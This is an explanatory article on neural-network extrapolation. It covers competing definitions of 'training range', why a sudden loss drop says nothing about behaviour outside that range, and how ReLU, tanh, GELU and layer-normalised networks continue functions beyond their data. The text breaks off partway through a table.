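# Extrapolation in neural networks and what a sudden drop in loss does and does not show

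## Loss curves, held-out data and the meaning of "training range"

Extrapolation, for a neural network, means correct prediction on inputs outside the range that its training data cover. A network trained to add numbers of up to five digits extrapolates if it also adds ten-digit numbers correctly. The loss curve, which tracks a network's error during training, is normally computed on inputs inside the range. Sometimes the curve stays almost flat for thousands of steps and then falls steeply. The network may then have learned the rule behind its data, but the drop doesn't show that it can apply the rule outside the range, because the curve doesn't measure loss there. Judging whether it can requires a definition of "outside".

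### What a loss curve records

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with a training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input with the right answer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on a set of examples. When the network predicts a quantity, a common loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer, averaged over the examples.

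Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and if it is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss can jump upwards. Most training runs estimate the slope from a small batch of examples at a time, which makes the loss curve jitter. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so the loss can drop at different steps in runs with different seeds. An abrupt drop is a fall in loss that is steep compared with the steps before and after it, and a plateau is a long stretch in which the loss hardly changes.

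A low training loss might only mean that the network has memorised the examples. To check for this, practitioners shuffle their data, set some aside (a fifth, say) as a validation set, and compute the loss on those held-out examples too. If the validation loss falls along with the training loss, memorisation alone cannot explain the improvement.

But the shuffle also guarantees that the validation set comes from the same distribution (the probability of each kind of input) as the training set. If 2,000 of 10,000 examples with one input variable are held out at random, the chance that a given held-out value lies outside the range of the 8,000 training values is 2/8,001, or about one in 4,000. More likely than not, the validation set contains no such value. Validation loss, like training loss, therefore measures error within the training range.

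*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes the common assumption in machine learning as being that the training data and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. It says that researchers proposed familiar remedies for poor generalisation, such as stopping training early, under this assumption. When the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the mismatch is called distribution shift. The usual aim is then the stricter one of keeping the network's worst error low across a set of environments, such as different hospitals, when the training data come from only a few of them.

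A distribution can shift without taking the inputs outside the training range. For example, a model trained mostly on small values might be tested mostly on large ones, but none larger than the largest in training. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives guarantees for extrapolation that depend only on the support of the test distribution, roughly the set of inputs it can produce, and not on how often it produces each one.

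### Three definitions of "inside"

Suppose a network predicts the fall in a patient's blood pressure from the doses of two drugs, A and B. The training records come from three groups of equal size: patients who took neither drug, patients who took about 10 mg of A alone, and patients who took about 10 mg of B alone. Doses within a group vary by a few tenths of a milligram, and the largest recorded dose of either drug is 10.3 mg.

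The simplest definition treats each variable separately. An input is inside the training range if each of its values lies between the smallest and largest training values of that variable. A patient on 9 mg of each of the two drugs is inside, since the largest training dose of each is 10.3 mg. *SURFACEBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods that recover the equation of a surface from sample points, uses this definition. If a method fits its equation on inputs between −5 and 5 along each axis, the test inputs come from the bands −10 to −5 and 5 to 10. The definition is easy to check because it needs only two numbers per variable. Its weakness is that it ignores combinations of values, so the patient counts as inside even though nobody in the records took both drugs.

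The convex hull takes combinations into account. Ord (2024) gives the standard definition in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. A convex combination of some points is a weighted average of them, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the convex hull is the set of all such averages. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the data. In the drug example, this area is a triangle. No training patient took more than 10.3 mg in total, so no weighted average of training patients exceeds that total either. The patient on 9 mg of each drug took 18 mg and therefore falls outside the hull, while a patient on 3 mg of each falls inside. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) is about this kind of problem, in which the data lie along the axes and the questions are about combinations.

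Ord reserves "extrapolation" for going further along directions in which the data vary. If every patient in the records is 40 years old, a prediction for a 60-year-old is what Ord calls hyperpolation, because the data contain no trend in age to continue.

The patient on 3 mg of each drug is inside both intervals and inside the hull, but nobody in the records resembles them. The third definition counts an input as inside only where the training distribution has appreciable probability, so it places this patient outside. It places 10.4 mg of A alone inside, because a third of the training data is close to that dose, even though the dose is just beyond the largest recorded one and therefore outside under the first two definitions.

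| Patient | Within each interval | Within the convex hull | Where training data are probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mg of A and 9 mg of B | inside | outside | outside |
| 3 mg of A and 3 mg of B | inside | inside | outside |
| 10.4 mg of A alone | outside | outside | inside |
| 20 mg of A alone | outside | outside | outside |

The third definition needs a measure of how typical an input is, and a cut-off. A bell-shaped distribution gives some probability to every value, so somebody has to decide what "appreciable" means. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, in units of the data's spread in that direction. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several standard formulas for a model's uncertainty share its form. The squared distance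 is fᵀGf, where f lists the new input's features, measured from the training average, and G is the inverse covariance matrix of the training features. They illustrate it with a point at the same straight-line distance from two sets of training data. The point's Mahalanobis distance from the narrower set is more than three times its Mahalanobis distance from the wider one.

This measure suits data that form a single cloud, but it fails on the raw doses in the drug example. The average patient took about 3.3 mg of each drug, so the patient on 3 mg of each lies almost exactly at the centre and scores as highly typical. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example would have shown that this patient was atypical.

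### The convex hull in many dimensions

With one variable the hull is an interval, and with two it looks like the natural boundary. But networks usually take hundreds or thousands of input variables, and the hull then behaves in a way that low-dimensional pictures do not suggest.

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training set and extrapolation if it does not, regardless of whether the prediction is right. They argue that above about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in the hull of any data set of practical size. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions in which this can happen.

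The amount of data needed to fill out the hull can grow rapidly with dimension. In 1988, Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem about points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the chance that a new point falls in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 for large d if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is 3.2 points for d = 10 and about 1.1 × 10¹³ for d = 100.

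The figure of three points for 10 dimensions cannot be a real count, because a hull in 10 dimensions needs at least 11 points to have any volume. This alone proves little, since the theorem concerns large d, but the half of the theorem that gives a probability near 1 also conflicts with a later result. In *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) prove that the hull of uniform points captures the volume of the ball only once N reaches roughly d^((d+1)/2), which is vastly more than the theorem's count. A count near 2^(d/2) is about where at least one of the points drawn from a ball first falls inside the hull of the others, which is a different event. For points from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), Bonnet and colleagues give a threshold of about e^(d/2).

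| Distribution of the points | Samples needed, roughly | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball, as Balestriero and colleagues state it | 2^(d/2)/d | 3 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Uniform in a ball, from Bonnet and colleagues | d^((d+1)/2) | 3 × 10⁵ | 10¹⁰¹ |
| Gaussian, from Bonnet and colleagues | e^(d/2) | 150 | 5 × 10²¹ |

All three formulas describe the limit of large d, so the column for 10 dimensions is only a guide. If anything, the correction strengthens the argument of Balestriero and colleagues, since no data set has 5 × 10²¹ examples.

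They also measured the effect on images, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They turned each image into 512 numbers, either by a random projection or with an image-recognition network, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and checked how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. The share was 81 to 95 per cent with 10 numbers, 12 to 52 per cent with 20, and 0 to 22 per cent with 30. By the Gaussian formula, the thresholds for these three cases are about 150, 22,000 and 3.3 million samples. The training sets had 50,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR and a million for ImageNet, so the share falls roughly where the formula predicts. The fit is loose at 20 numbers, where ImageNet's million training images far exceed the threshold of 22,000 but fewer than half of the test images lay inside the hull. Compared with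 the 10 to 30 numbers tested, a whole MNIST image has 784 pixels, and an ImageNet image in their experiments has 150,528 input values.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* also reports that test images lie well outside the training hull, both in pixel space and in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a trained network. The argument is still in use, and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* cites it as a reason to treat generalisation in high dimensions as an extrapolation problem.

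Image classifiers nevertheless do well on these test images. A new handwritten 7, for example, is outside the hull in 784 dimensions but is still an ordinary 7. If the hull marks the edge of the training range, then ordinary accuracy on held-out data is already extrapolation, and the boundary no longer separates the inputs on which networks succeed from those on which they fail. Balestriero and colleagues accept this and conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, and that the field needs better geometric definitions. Nothing in their paper supports the claim that networks extrapolate well in the everyday sense, though its title could be read that way.

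Under the interval definition, with 100 continuous input variables and 50,000 training examples, the chance that a new example from the same distribution falls outside at least one interval is at most 200/50,001, or about 0.4 per cent. The same validation set can therefore be over 99 per cent inside the training range by the interval definition and almost entirely outside it by the convex hull definition.

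### Whether better coordinates rescue the hull

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull looks empty of new points only because Balestriero and colleagues computed it in the wrong space. His example uses two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity, each with a bell-shaped response that peaks at a different value. On the number line, any value between two training values lies inside their hull. When the two neurons' responses are plotted against each other, these values trace a curve, but the hull of the two training points is the straight segment between the curve's ends, so every intermediate value falls outside it.

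He then looked for such hidden lines in small networks trained to classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. He recorded the 128 activity values of each network's last hidden layer and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and reconstructs the input from it. Eight numbers in the narrow layer, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

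Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They took the corners of a hypercube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and ran eight popular methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The drawings lost that property and made the data look far more like interpolation than they were. Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder is less open to the charge, because it has to rebuild the original activities and so cannot throw much away. It does bend the space, though, and bending can move a point from outside a hull to inside it. Both sides have probably measured correctly. Hull membership depends on the coordinates, and neither the data nor the network singles out one set of coordinates as the right one. (A feature map, a fixed transformation of the input before the network sees it, can change what counts as inside in the same way.)

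The two papers agree on the practical question. With 16 numbers in the narrow layer, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right. Hull membership added little, and its effect varied across data sets and architectures. Images just outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, while those inside the hull but far from any training image were at risk of being misclassified. These were small networks tested on two easy image collections, and some of the distance measures did not follow the pattern for one weak type of model on CIFAR-10.

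Distance is therefore the better predictor of error for such classifiers, but it does not determine which inputs a network could get right. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. For a model that had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answer to 56.3 per cent of the distant queries. Ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to those queries, and distance-based measures rated the queries as the most uncertain of all. An input can be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. People who say that a network has learned the rule have this situation in mind.

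### Naming the property before reading the curve

Since the definitions disagree this much, "the model works outside its training range" has no fixed meaning until someone states the range. The most useful way to state it is to name a property of the inputs and give the values that the training data cover. The property can be numerical value (doses of A from 0 to 10.3 mg), length (sums of numbers with at most five digits) or combination (each drug alone and never both together). One data set can have several ranges, and a network may extrapolate along one and fail along another. The property is harder to pin down for a model trained on text, but it still has to be named.

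Researchers have to define "training range" before anyone reads the loss curve, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the definition that suits the result. A supporter can call any correct answer on the validation set extrapolation by defining the range as the convex hull of the training inputs. A sceptic can dismiss a real success by choosing coordinates in which the test inputs fall inside the range.

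After stating the training range, anyone assessing an abrupt drop can check for artefacts. A change in the learning rate, a change in the order of the data, or a metric that jumps while the predictions improve smoothly can each produce a steep fall without the network learning a new rule. If these are ruled out, the next step is to identify what the network learned, because a shortcut that works only within the range can give the same in-range loss as a rule that works everywhere. The last step is to test the network on inputs outside the range. This order puts the easier checks first and makes the final result easier to interpret. But only the last step tests the claim directly, so someone with time for just one check after stating the range should choose that one.

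## Why error inside the training range does not fix behaviour outside it

Two functions can have almost the same values everywhere inside a training range and very different values outside it. The sine function and one of its Taylor polynomials are an example. A network that has learned either function has low loss inside the range, so the loss curve does not show which one it has learned.

### The sine function and its Taylor polynomial

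A Taylor polynomial approximates a function near one point by matching its value and its first few derivatives there. For sin(x) around 0, the polynomial of degree 9 is

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Suppose the training range runs from −π to π, one full period of the sine. Inside this range, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. Outside it, the ninth-power term soon dominates the polynomial.

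| x | Position | sin(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | inside | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | edge of the range | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | outside | −1 | −0.44 |
| 2π | outside | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | outside | 0 | 796 |

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 units, on 128 noise-free values of the sine between −π and π. One network received x, and the other received the feature map (sin x, cos x) instead. Within the training range, both ended with an error of about 0.3 per cent of the sine's average size. Between π and 3π, the error was still 0.3 per cent for the network with the feature map, but it was 155.9 per cent for the network that received x, which is worse than the 100 per cent error from outputting 0 for every input.

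By the same measure, T(x) has an in-range error of about 0.1 per cent, lower than either network's. An in-range error of 0.3 per cent therefore does not rule out the polynomial or the many other functions that fit about as well.

The feature map works because it places every number on a circle, where x and x + 2π land on the same point. Inputs between π and 3π fall on points that the training data already cover, so the network only has to interpolate. It also receives the right answer, sin x, as one of its two inputs. The experiment shows that two networks can have matching errors inside the training range and errors that differ about 520-fold outside it. Because the feature map supplies the repetition, the experiment is no evidence that a network can discover on its own that a function repeats.

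No choice of features is right for every function. Aguilar and colleagues also used SINDy, a method that fits a sparse combination of terms from a list, and let it use powers of x up to the ninth. It had 0.0 per cent error both inside and outside the training range when trained on values of T(x). The same method, trained on values of the sine, again had 0.0 per cent error inside the range but more than 9,999 per cent outside.

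### How much in-range data can decide

The sine and T(x) do differ slightly inside the range, so enough precise measurements could tell them apart. Aguilar and colleagues give the limit in their Proposition 1. Suppose that one of two functions, P₁ or P₂, produced the data, which consist of n measurements at random inputs from the training range. Each measurement carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square gap between the two functions on the range is at most ε. A test is any rule that takes the data and names one of the functions. Then

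worst-case chance of naming the right function ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Every rule has two success rates, one for when P₁ is the true function and one for when P₂ is. Its worst case is the lower of the two, which is 1/2 for tossing a coin and 0 for always naming P₁.

The proof treats the n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. If P₁ is true, noise scatters this point around the list of P₁'s values at the n inputs, and if P₂ is true, around the list of P₂'s values. The two lists are typically no more than √n · ε apart. The best rule picks the nearer list, and it fails only when noise moves the point more than half the distance between the lists toward the wrong one. Since the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the rule succeeds with probability Φ(distance / 2σ). Averaging over the random inputs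 then gives the bound.

| Samples n | Noise σ | Gap ε | √n · ε / 2σ | Upper limit on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.9999997 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| any number | any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With 100 samples, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, no rule can guarantee better than a 69 per cent chance of being right. With 10,000 samples, the limit is so close to 100 per cent that it no longer constrains anything. Aguilar and colleagues report a gap of 0.0016 for the sine and T(x). At that gap and the same noise, no rule can guarantee a 95 per cent chance of being right with fewer than about 42,000 samples.

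The bound also applies to loss curves. A training run computes its loss curve from the in-range data and the random choices fixed by the seed, so a rule such as "name the sine if the loss drops abruptly" is a test in the sense of the proposition. The same is true of rules that use the timing of the drop or the final loss. The loss can come from the training data or the validation set, but if a rule uses validation loss, the validation examples count towards n.

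An abrupt drop in loss does rule out functions that fit badly. On the sine, a network that always answers 0 has a mean squared error of 0.5, while T(x) has one of about 0.0000026. If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.0000026, a factor of nearly 200,000, the network can no longer be computing a constant or a straight line, but it could still be computing T(x), which is wrong by 796 at 3π. With noise of 0.1 in the measurements, the sine and T(x) would have almost the same expected loss, 0.01 for the sine and 0.0100026 for T(x).

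### Near-equal fits

Proposition 1 does not explain the failure in the sine experiment. The 128 training values had no noise, so the bound permits certainty there, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who knew both formulas could tell them apart from one exact value at π, where the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 0.007. A training run instead searches a very large set of functions and stops at one that fits well, although many others would have fitted about as well.

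The statistician Leo Breiman described this multiplicity as the Rashomon effect, and researchers now call the collection of near-equal fits the Rashomon set. If L(h) is the loss of a function h and L* is the lowest loss that any available function reaches, the set contains every h with

L(h) ≤ L* + τ

where τ is a small tolerance. A drop in loss brings a network into this set, and everything in the set is compatible with the curve from then on.

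Networks that behave differently outside the training range can have exactly the same error inside it. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a small network on the line y = 2x + 1 with inputs from 0 to 1.98. Its six hidden units were ReLUs, which output 0 below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. In one version, the sixth unit's threshold started at 2. No training input reached it, so the unit output 0 throughout training and its threshold received no updates. Above 2, the unit switches on and changes the prediction's slope by an amount that training never adjusted. That amount has no effect on the loss inside the range, however much in-range data is used. The loss outside the range stayed higher than in a version where all six thresholds started at 1.

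Near ties can mislead standard methods of selection as well. Aguilar and colleagues gave cross-validation a choice of four models for 200 slightly noisy values of the sine between −π and 0. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts (five here), fits each model on all but one part, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The candidates were a model built on sin x and cos x, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9 and a straight line. In 300 trials, cross-validation picked the model with sin x and cos x 244 times, or 81.3 per cent. The other 56 choices all went to the two polynomials, and the success rate stayed near 80 per cent as the researchers varied the noise from 0.001 to 1. That is much better than chance, but the list was short and the right answer was on it. (Samples from just past the boundary identified the right model every time.)

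In another experiment, the target repeated in two input variables, and the researchers compared a feature map with the right frequency to one whose frequency was 10 per cent too low. Inside the training range, the wrong map had an average error of 0.004, against 0.008 for the right one. Outside the range, the wrong map's error was 0.258, while the right map's stayed at 0.008. With three seeds, the in-range difference is within the run-to-run variation, so the wrong map may not really fit better there, but its in-range error did not show that it would do badly outside the range.

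The random seed can determine which of several nearly equal fits training produces. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and repeated the training with five seeds. They scored each run by its AUC, the chance that a tumour image receives a higher score than a normal one. The five networks performed almost identically on the training hospitals, with an average AUC of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 0.0001 across seeds. On a hospital that stained its samples differently, the average fell to 0.754 and the standard deviation rose to 0.059, several hundred times as large.

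*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same pattern in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. Its examples are sets of models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently once in use. The general reason, according to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), is that training minimises average error over in-range data, which by definition leaves performance on other distributions undetermined.

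### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and for any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance throughout the set. This is weaker than the claim that neural networks can approximate any function, and it does not imply that a large enough network can follow the true function everywhere.

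The restriction to bounded inputs matters because many common continuous functions have no uniform approximation by networks once the inputs can be arbitrarily large, as *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) points out. The sine is one example. A network of tanh units (units whose output levels off in both directions) that receives x itself must approach a constant as x grows. Any constant is at least 1 away from the sine somewhere in every period, so the largest error over the whole line cannot fall below 1, however large the network is. *Universal Function Approximation on Graphs* (2020) has a related result for ReLU networks. The function such a network computes is made of straight pieces, and x³ eventually outgrows the last of them. Rocha and colleagues explain that extra layers don't remove the problem, because the layers add detail inside the bounded set and the data still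 don't constrain the function outside it.

Choosing a larger bounded set does not help either, because the theorem covers which functions networks can represent and does not identify the one that training will find. Between −3π and 3π, it guarantees that some network follows the sine closely, but also that other networks closely follow T(x) or any continuous curve that agrees with the sine up to π and then departs from it. If anything, this makes the difficulty worse, since it implies that for every continuous way of extending the curve beyond the training range, there is a large network that follows it and fits the training data about equally well.

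### Whether simplicity picks the right function

Many functions fit the training data, but training does not select among them at random. The best objection to the argument so far is that training favours simple functions, and the simplest function that fits the data is often the true rule. Scientists reason similarly when they prefer a short law to a complicated curve through the same measurements.

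Good evidence supports the first half of the objection. If someone draws a network's weights at random many times, some functions turn up far more often than others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that the functions favoured in this way have low complexity. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), there is evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its description grows longer.

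Proposition 1 does not refute the objection. A rule that always picks the simpler function is right whenever that function is the true one, and the proposition limits only the lower of the rule's two success rates. The fact that some preference is always necessary does not refute the objection either. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling, and the usual answer is that the real world is more regular than this average assumes. But the sine and T(x) are both regular, so the objection holds only if some kind of simplicity distinguishes them and training actually follows it.

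It is unclear whether sin(x) or T(x) is simpler. sin(x) has the shorter description in a language with a symbol for the sine, but in a language with only arithmetic it needs infinitely many terms, while T(x) needs five. Aguilar and colleagues add that both functions are smooth and are short combinations of some fixed set of terms, so a general limit on complexity does not exclude either. Another of their pairs, x² and 4^(x−1), is even harder to rank because both formulas are short. These functions differ by less than 0.27 between x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144.

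The network that received x chose neither the sine nor T(x). Its prediction was a smooth curve that eventually levelled off, with an error outside the range of 155.9 per cent measured against the sine and 100.6 per cent measured against T(x). When Aguilar and colleagues trained the same kind of network on values of T(x), the two errors were 154.3 and 100.5 per cent. The network apparently continued in much the same way whichever function it had seen. If it had a preference for simple functions, the preference was for a third one. (A forecaster pretrained on many time series did much better on the sine, but it continued T(x) as a sine too.)

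The sine result may not rule out a preference for simplicity, because one period contains no repetition to suggest a repeating rule. Another of their experiments trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on a sequence that did repeat. The correct label depended only on the position within a cycle of 64. Training covered four complete cycles, and the test continued for two more. Repeating the cycle is surely the simplest continuation by ordinary standards. But a transformer with a standard way of encoding position made no errors inside the training range and 98.4 per cent errors outside it, where guessing would give 99.6 per cent. With the exact period built into the encoding, the errors outside the range disappeared.

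In a further version, the transformer could learn its own frequencies, so it could have learned the repeating rule. Every run had 0.0 per cent error inside the range. Outside it, the average error over three seeds was 66.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would produce. Training can evidently find the simple rule, but not reliably, and the error inside the range doesn't show which runs found it.

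The objection does hold when the true function is among those the network favours. Rocha and colleagues use the example of |x|, which consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner recovers both lines and continues them with essentially no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three teeth it does not produce the other forty-seven. A person would find the sawtooth almost as simple as |x|, but for the network the simple continuation is a straight line in both cases, which is right only for |x|.

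No theorem lets us infer a network's behaviour outside the training range from its error inside it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reviews explanations that attribute networks' generalisation to a preference for simpler models. Classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves a link to generalisation, whereas the newer accounts define it for individual models and have no such proof. Even the classical proof covers only new examples from the training distribution. Anyone who defends an extrapolation claim by appeal to simplicity therefore has to show that the true rule is simple by the measure relevant to that network, which depends on the architecture and the form of the input.

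## How trained networks continue a function beyond their data

A trained network predicts an output for every input, however far from the training examples. The data do not determine the distant predictions, but the network's design narrows them down greatly. The most important part of the design is often the activation function, the fixed formula that each hidden unit applies to its input. Networks of ReLU units continue in straight lines, while networks of tanh units level off. Training sets the slope or the level but normally cannot change the type of continuation.

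### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

A network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLU units computes

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙx + bₙ)

Each unit switches on or off at a single threshold, x = −b/w. To the right of the largest threshold, units with positive w stay on and those with negative w stay off, so the prediction is a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line.

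A ReLU network with several inputs also becomes linear far enough along any ray from the origin. Points on a ray have the form t·v, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance. A unit in the first layer with weights w and bias b receives t(w·v) + b, and once t is large, the sign of w·v determines whether the unit is on. The layer's output is then linear in t, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) use this argument in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* to prove the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth.

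Suppose the target is x² and the training range runs from −3 to 3. Six hidden units are enough for a fair approximation:

f(x) = 9 − 5·max(0, x + 3) + 2·[max(0, x + 2) + max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)]

This function equals x² at every whole number in the range and joins those points with straight segments. From x = 2 onwards it is the line 5x − 6, so it gives 24 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. More units make the segments shorter:

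| Hidden units | Largest error inside the range | Slope of the last segment | Prediction at 6 (target 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 5 | 24 |
| 60 | 0.0025 | 5.9 | 26.7 |
| 600 | 0.000025 | 5.99 | 26.97 |

From the top row to the bottom, the mean squared error inside the range falls by a factor of 100 million, but the error at x = 6 only falls from 12 to about 9. The last segment approaches the line 6x − 9, which is the tangent to x² at x = 3. The gap between x² and this line is (x − 3)², which reaches 9,409 at x = 100.

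More data inside the range doesn't remove the gap either. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on x², using between 5 and 150 training points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of thresholds the networks actually used only rose from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the thresholds, and there was no data outside the range to guide their placement there.

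### Linear targets and the directions the data cover

The argument so far shows that a network's prediction must eventually become a straight line, but not that it does so soon after the data ends. A threshold beyond the edge of the data, like the one in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, can still bend the prediction there. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provided evidence that predictions do straighten soon. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training data. The lines always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in those predictions, across the different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes they tested.

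They also proved that the slope along a ray approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/t. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from the experiments.

A ReLU network can be accurate far outside its training range only if the target function is nearly straight along each ray from the origin. In tests by Xu and colleagues, these networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but is straight along each of these rays.

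A ReLU network can extrapolate wrongly even when the target is linear. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) fits y = 2x perfectly on positive inputs but outputs 0 for every negative one. Linear regression cannot make this mistake because it fits a single slope, whereas a ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of zero. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the idealised regime, a network learns a linear target everywhere if the data are plentiful and the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When they fixed one input variable or restricted some variables to one sign, the errors outside the training range grew much larger. The drug records described earlier do not meet the condition on directions because nobody took both drugs, so the theorem would not guarantee a correct prediction for a patient on both, even if the two effects simply added up.

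The linear account also explains some successes. Graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, had worked on graphs larger than any in training. One of the tasks was finding shortest paths, which the Bellman–Ford algorithm solves by repeating a single update:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

The minimum is the only nonlinear step. If the architecture computes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn an addition, which it can extrapolate correctly. The more common design sums over neighbours, so the trained part has to approximate the minimum. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on unseen graph sizes, structures and edge lengths, and the version with the built-in minimum did far better. The choice of design mattered much less within the training range.

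They got a similar improvement by changing the input. For bodies moving under gravity, they gave the network the term mass × displacement / distance³ for each pair. This term can be calculated from the masses and positions the network already had, but adding it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. In both cases a person had supplied the nonlinear step, so these successes are not evidence that training discovered it.

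### Other activations and layer normalisation

Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray. The constant need not be close to the last training value. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with sigmoid units, which also level off in both directions. The predictions flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at both ends of that range.

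GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit flattens on one side and rises in a straight line on the other, but a trained network usually contains units that face both ways, so it grows on both sides. This happened in 14 of the 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x². One of the networks predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000.

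Layer normalisation changes how all of these networks extrapolate. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Far out along a ray, a ReLU layer's values and their standard deviation both grow in proportion to t, so t cancels and the output settles towards a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, extend the theory of Xu and colleagues to deeper networks. They prove that, for some training sets, the predictions of infinitely wide ReLU networks without layer normalisation grow without limit, and that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction bounded for any training set.

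Bounded predictions can be more accurate beyond the training data. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on smaller proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variance in the target for the larger proteins, compared with 31 per cent for those without it. For the smaller proteins, the figures were about 60 and 58 per cent. But on a toy problem with a straight-line target, the plain ReLU network extrapolated correctly, while the normalised networks' predictions wrongly levelled off.

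### Drift towards a constant in high dimensions

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictions of image and text models often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for a regressor trained on squared error it is the average training label.

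They trained models on eight data sets and tested them on shifted inputs:

| Training data | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | artificially corrupted copies |
| ImageNet photographs | sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome product images | photographs, clip art and art |
| Two sets from the BREEDS benchmark (living and non-living things) | unseen subtypes of the same classes |
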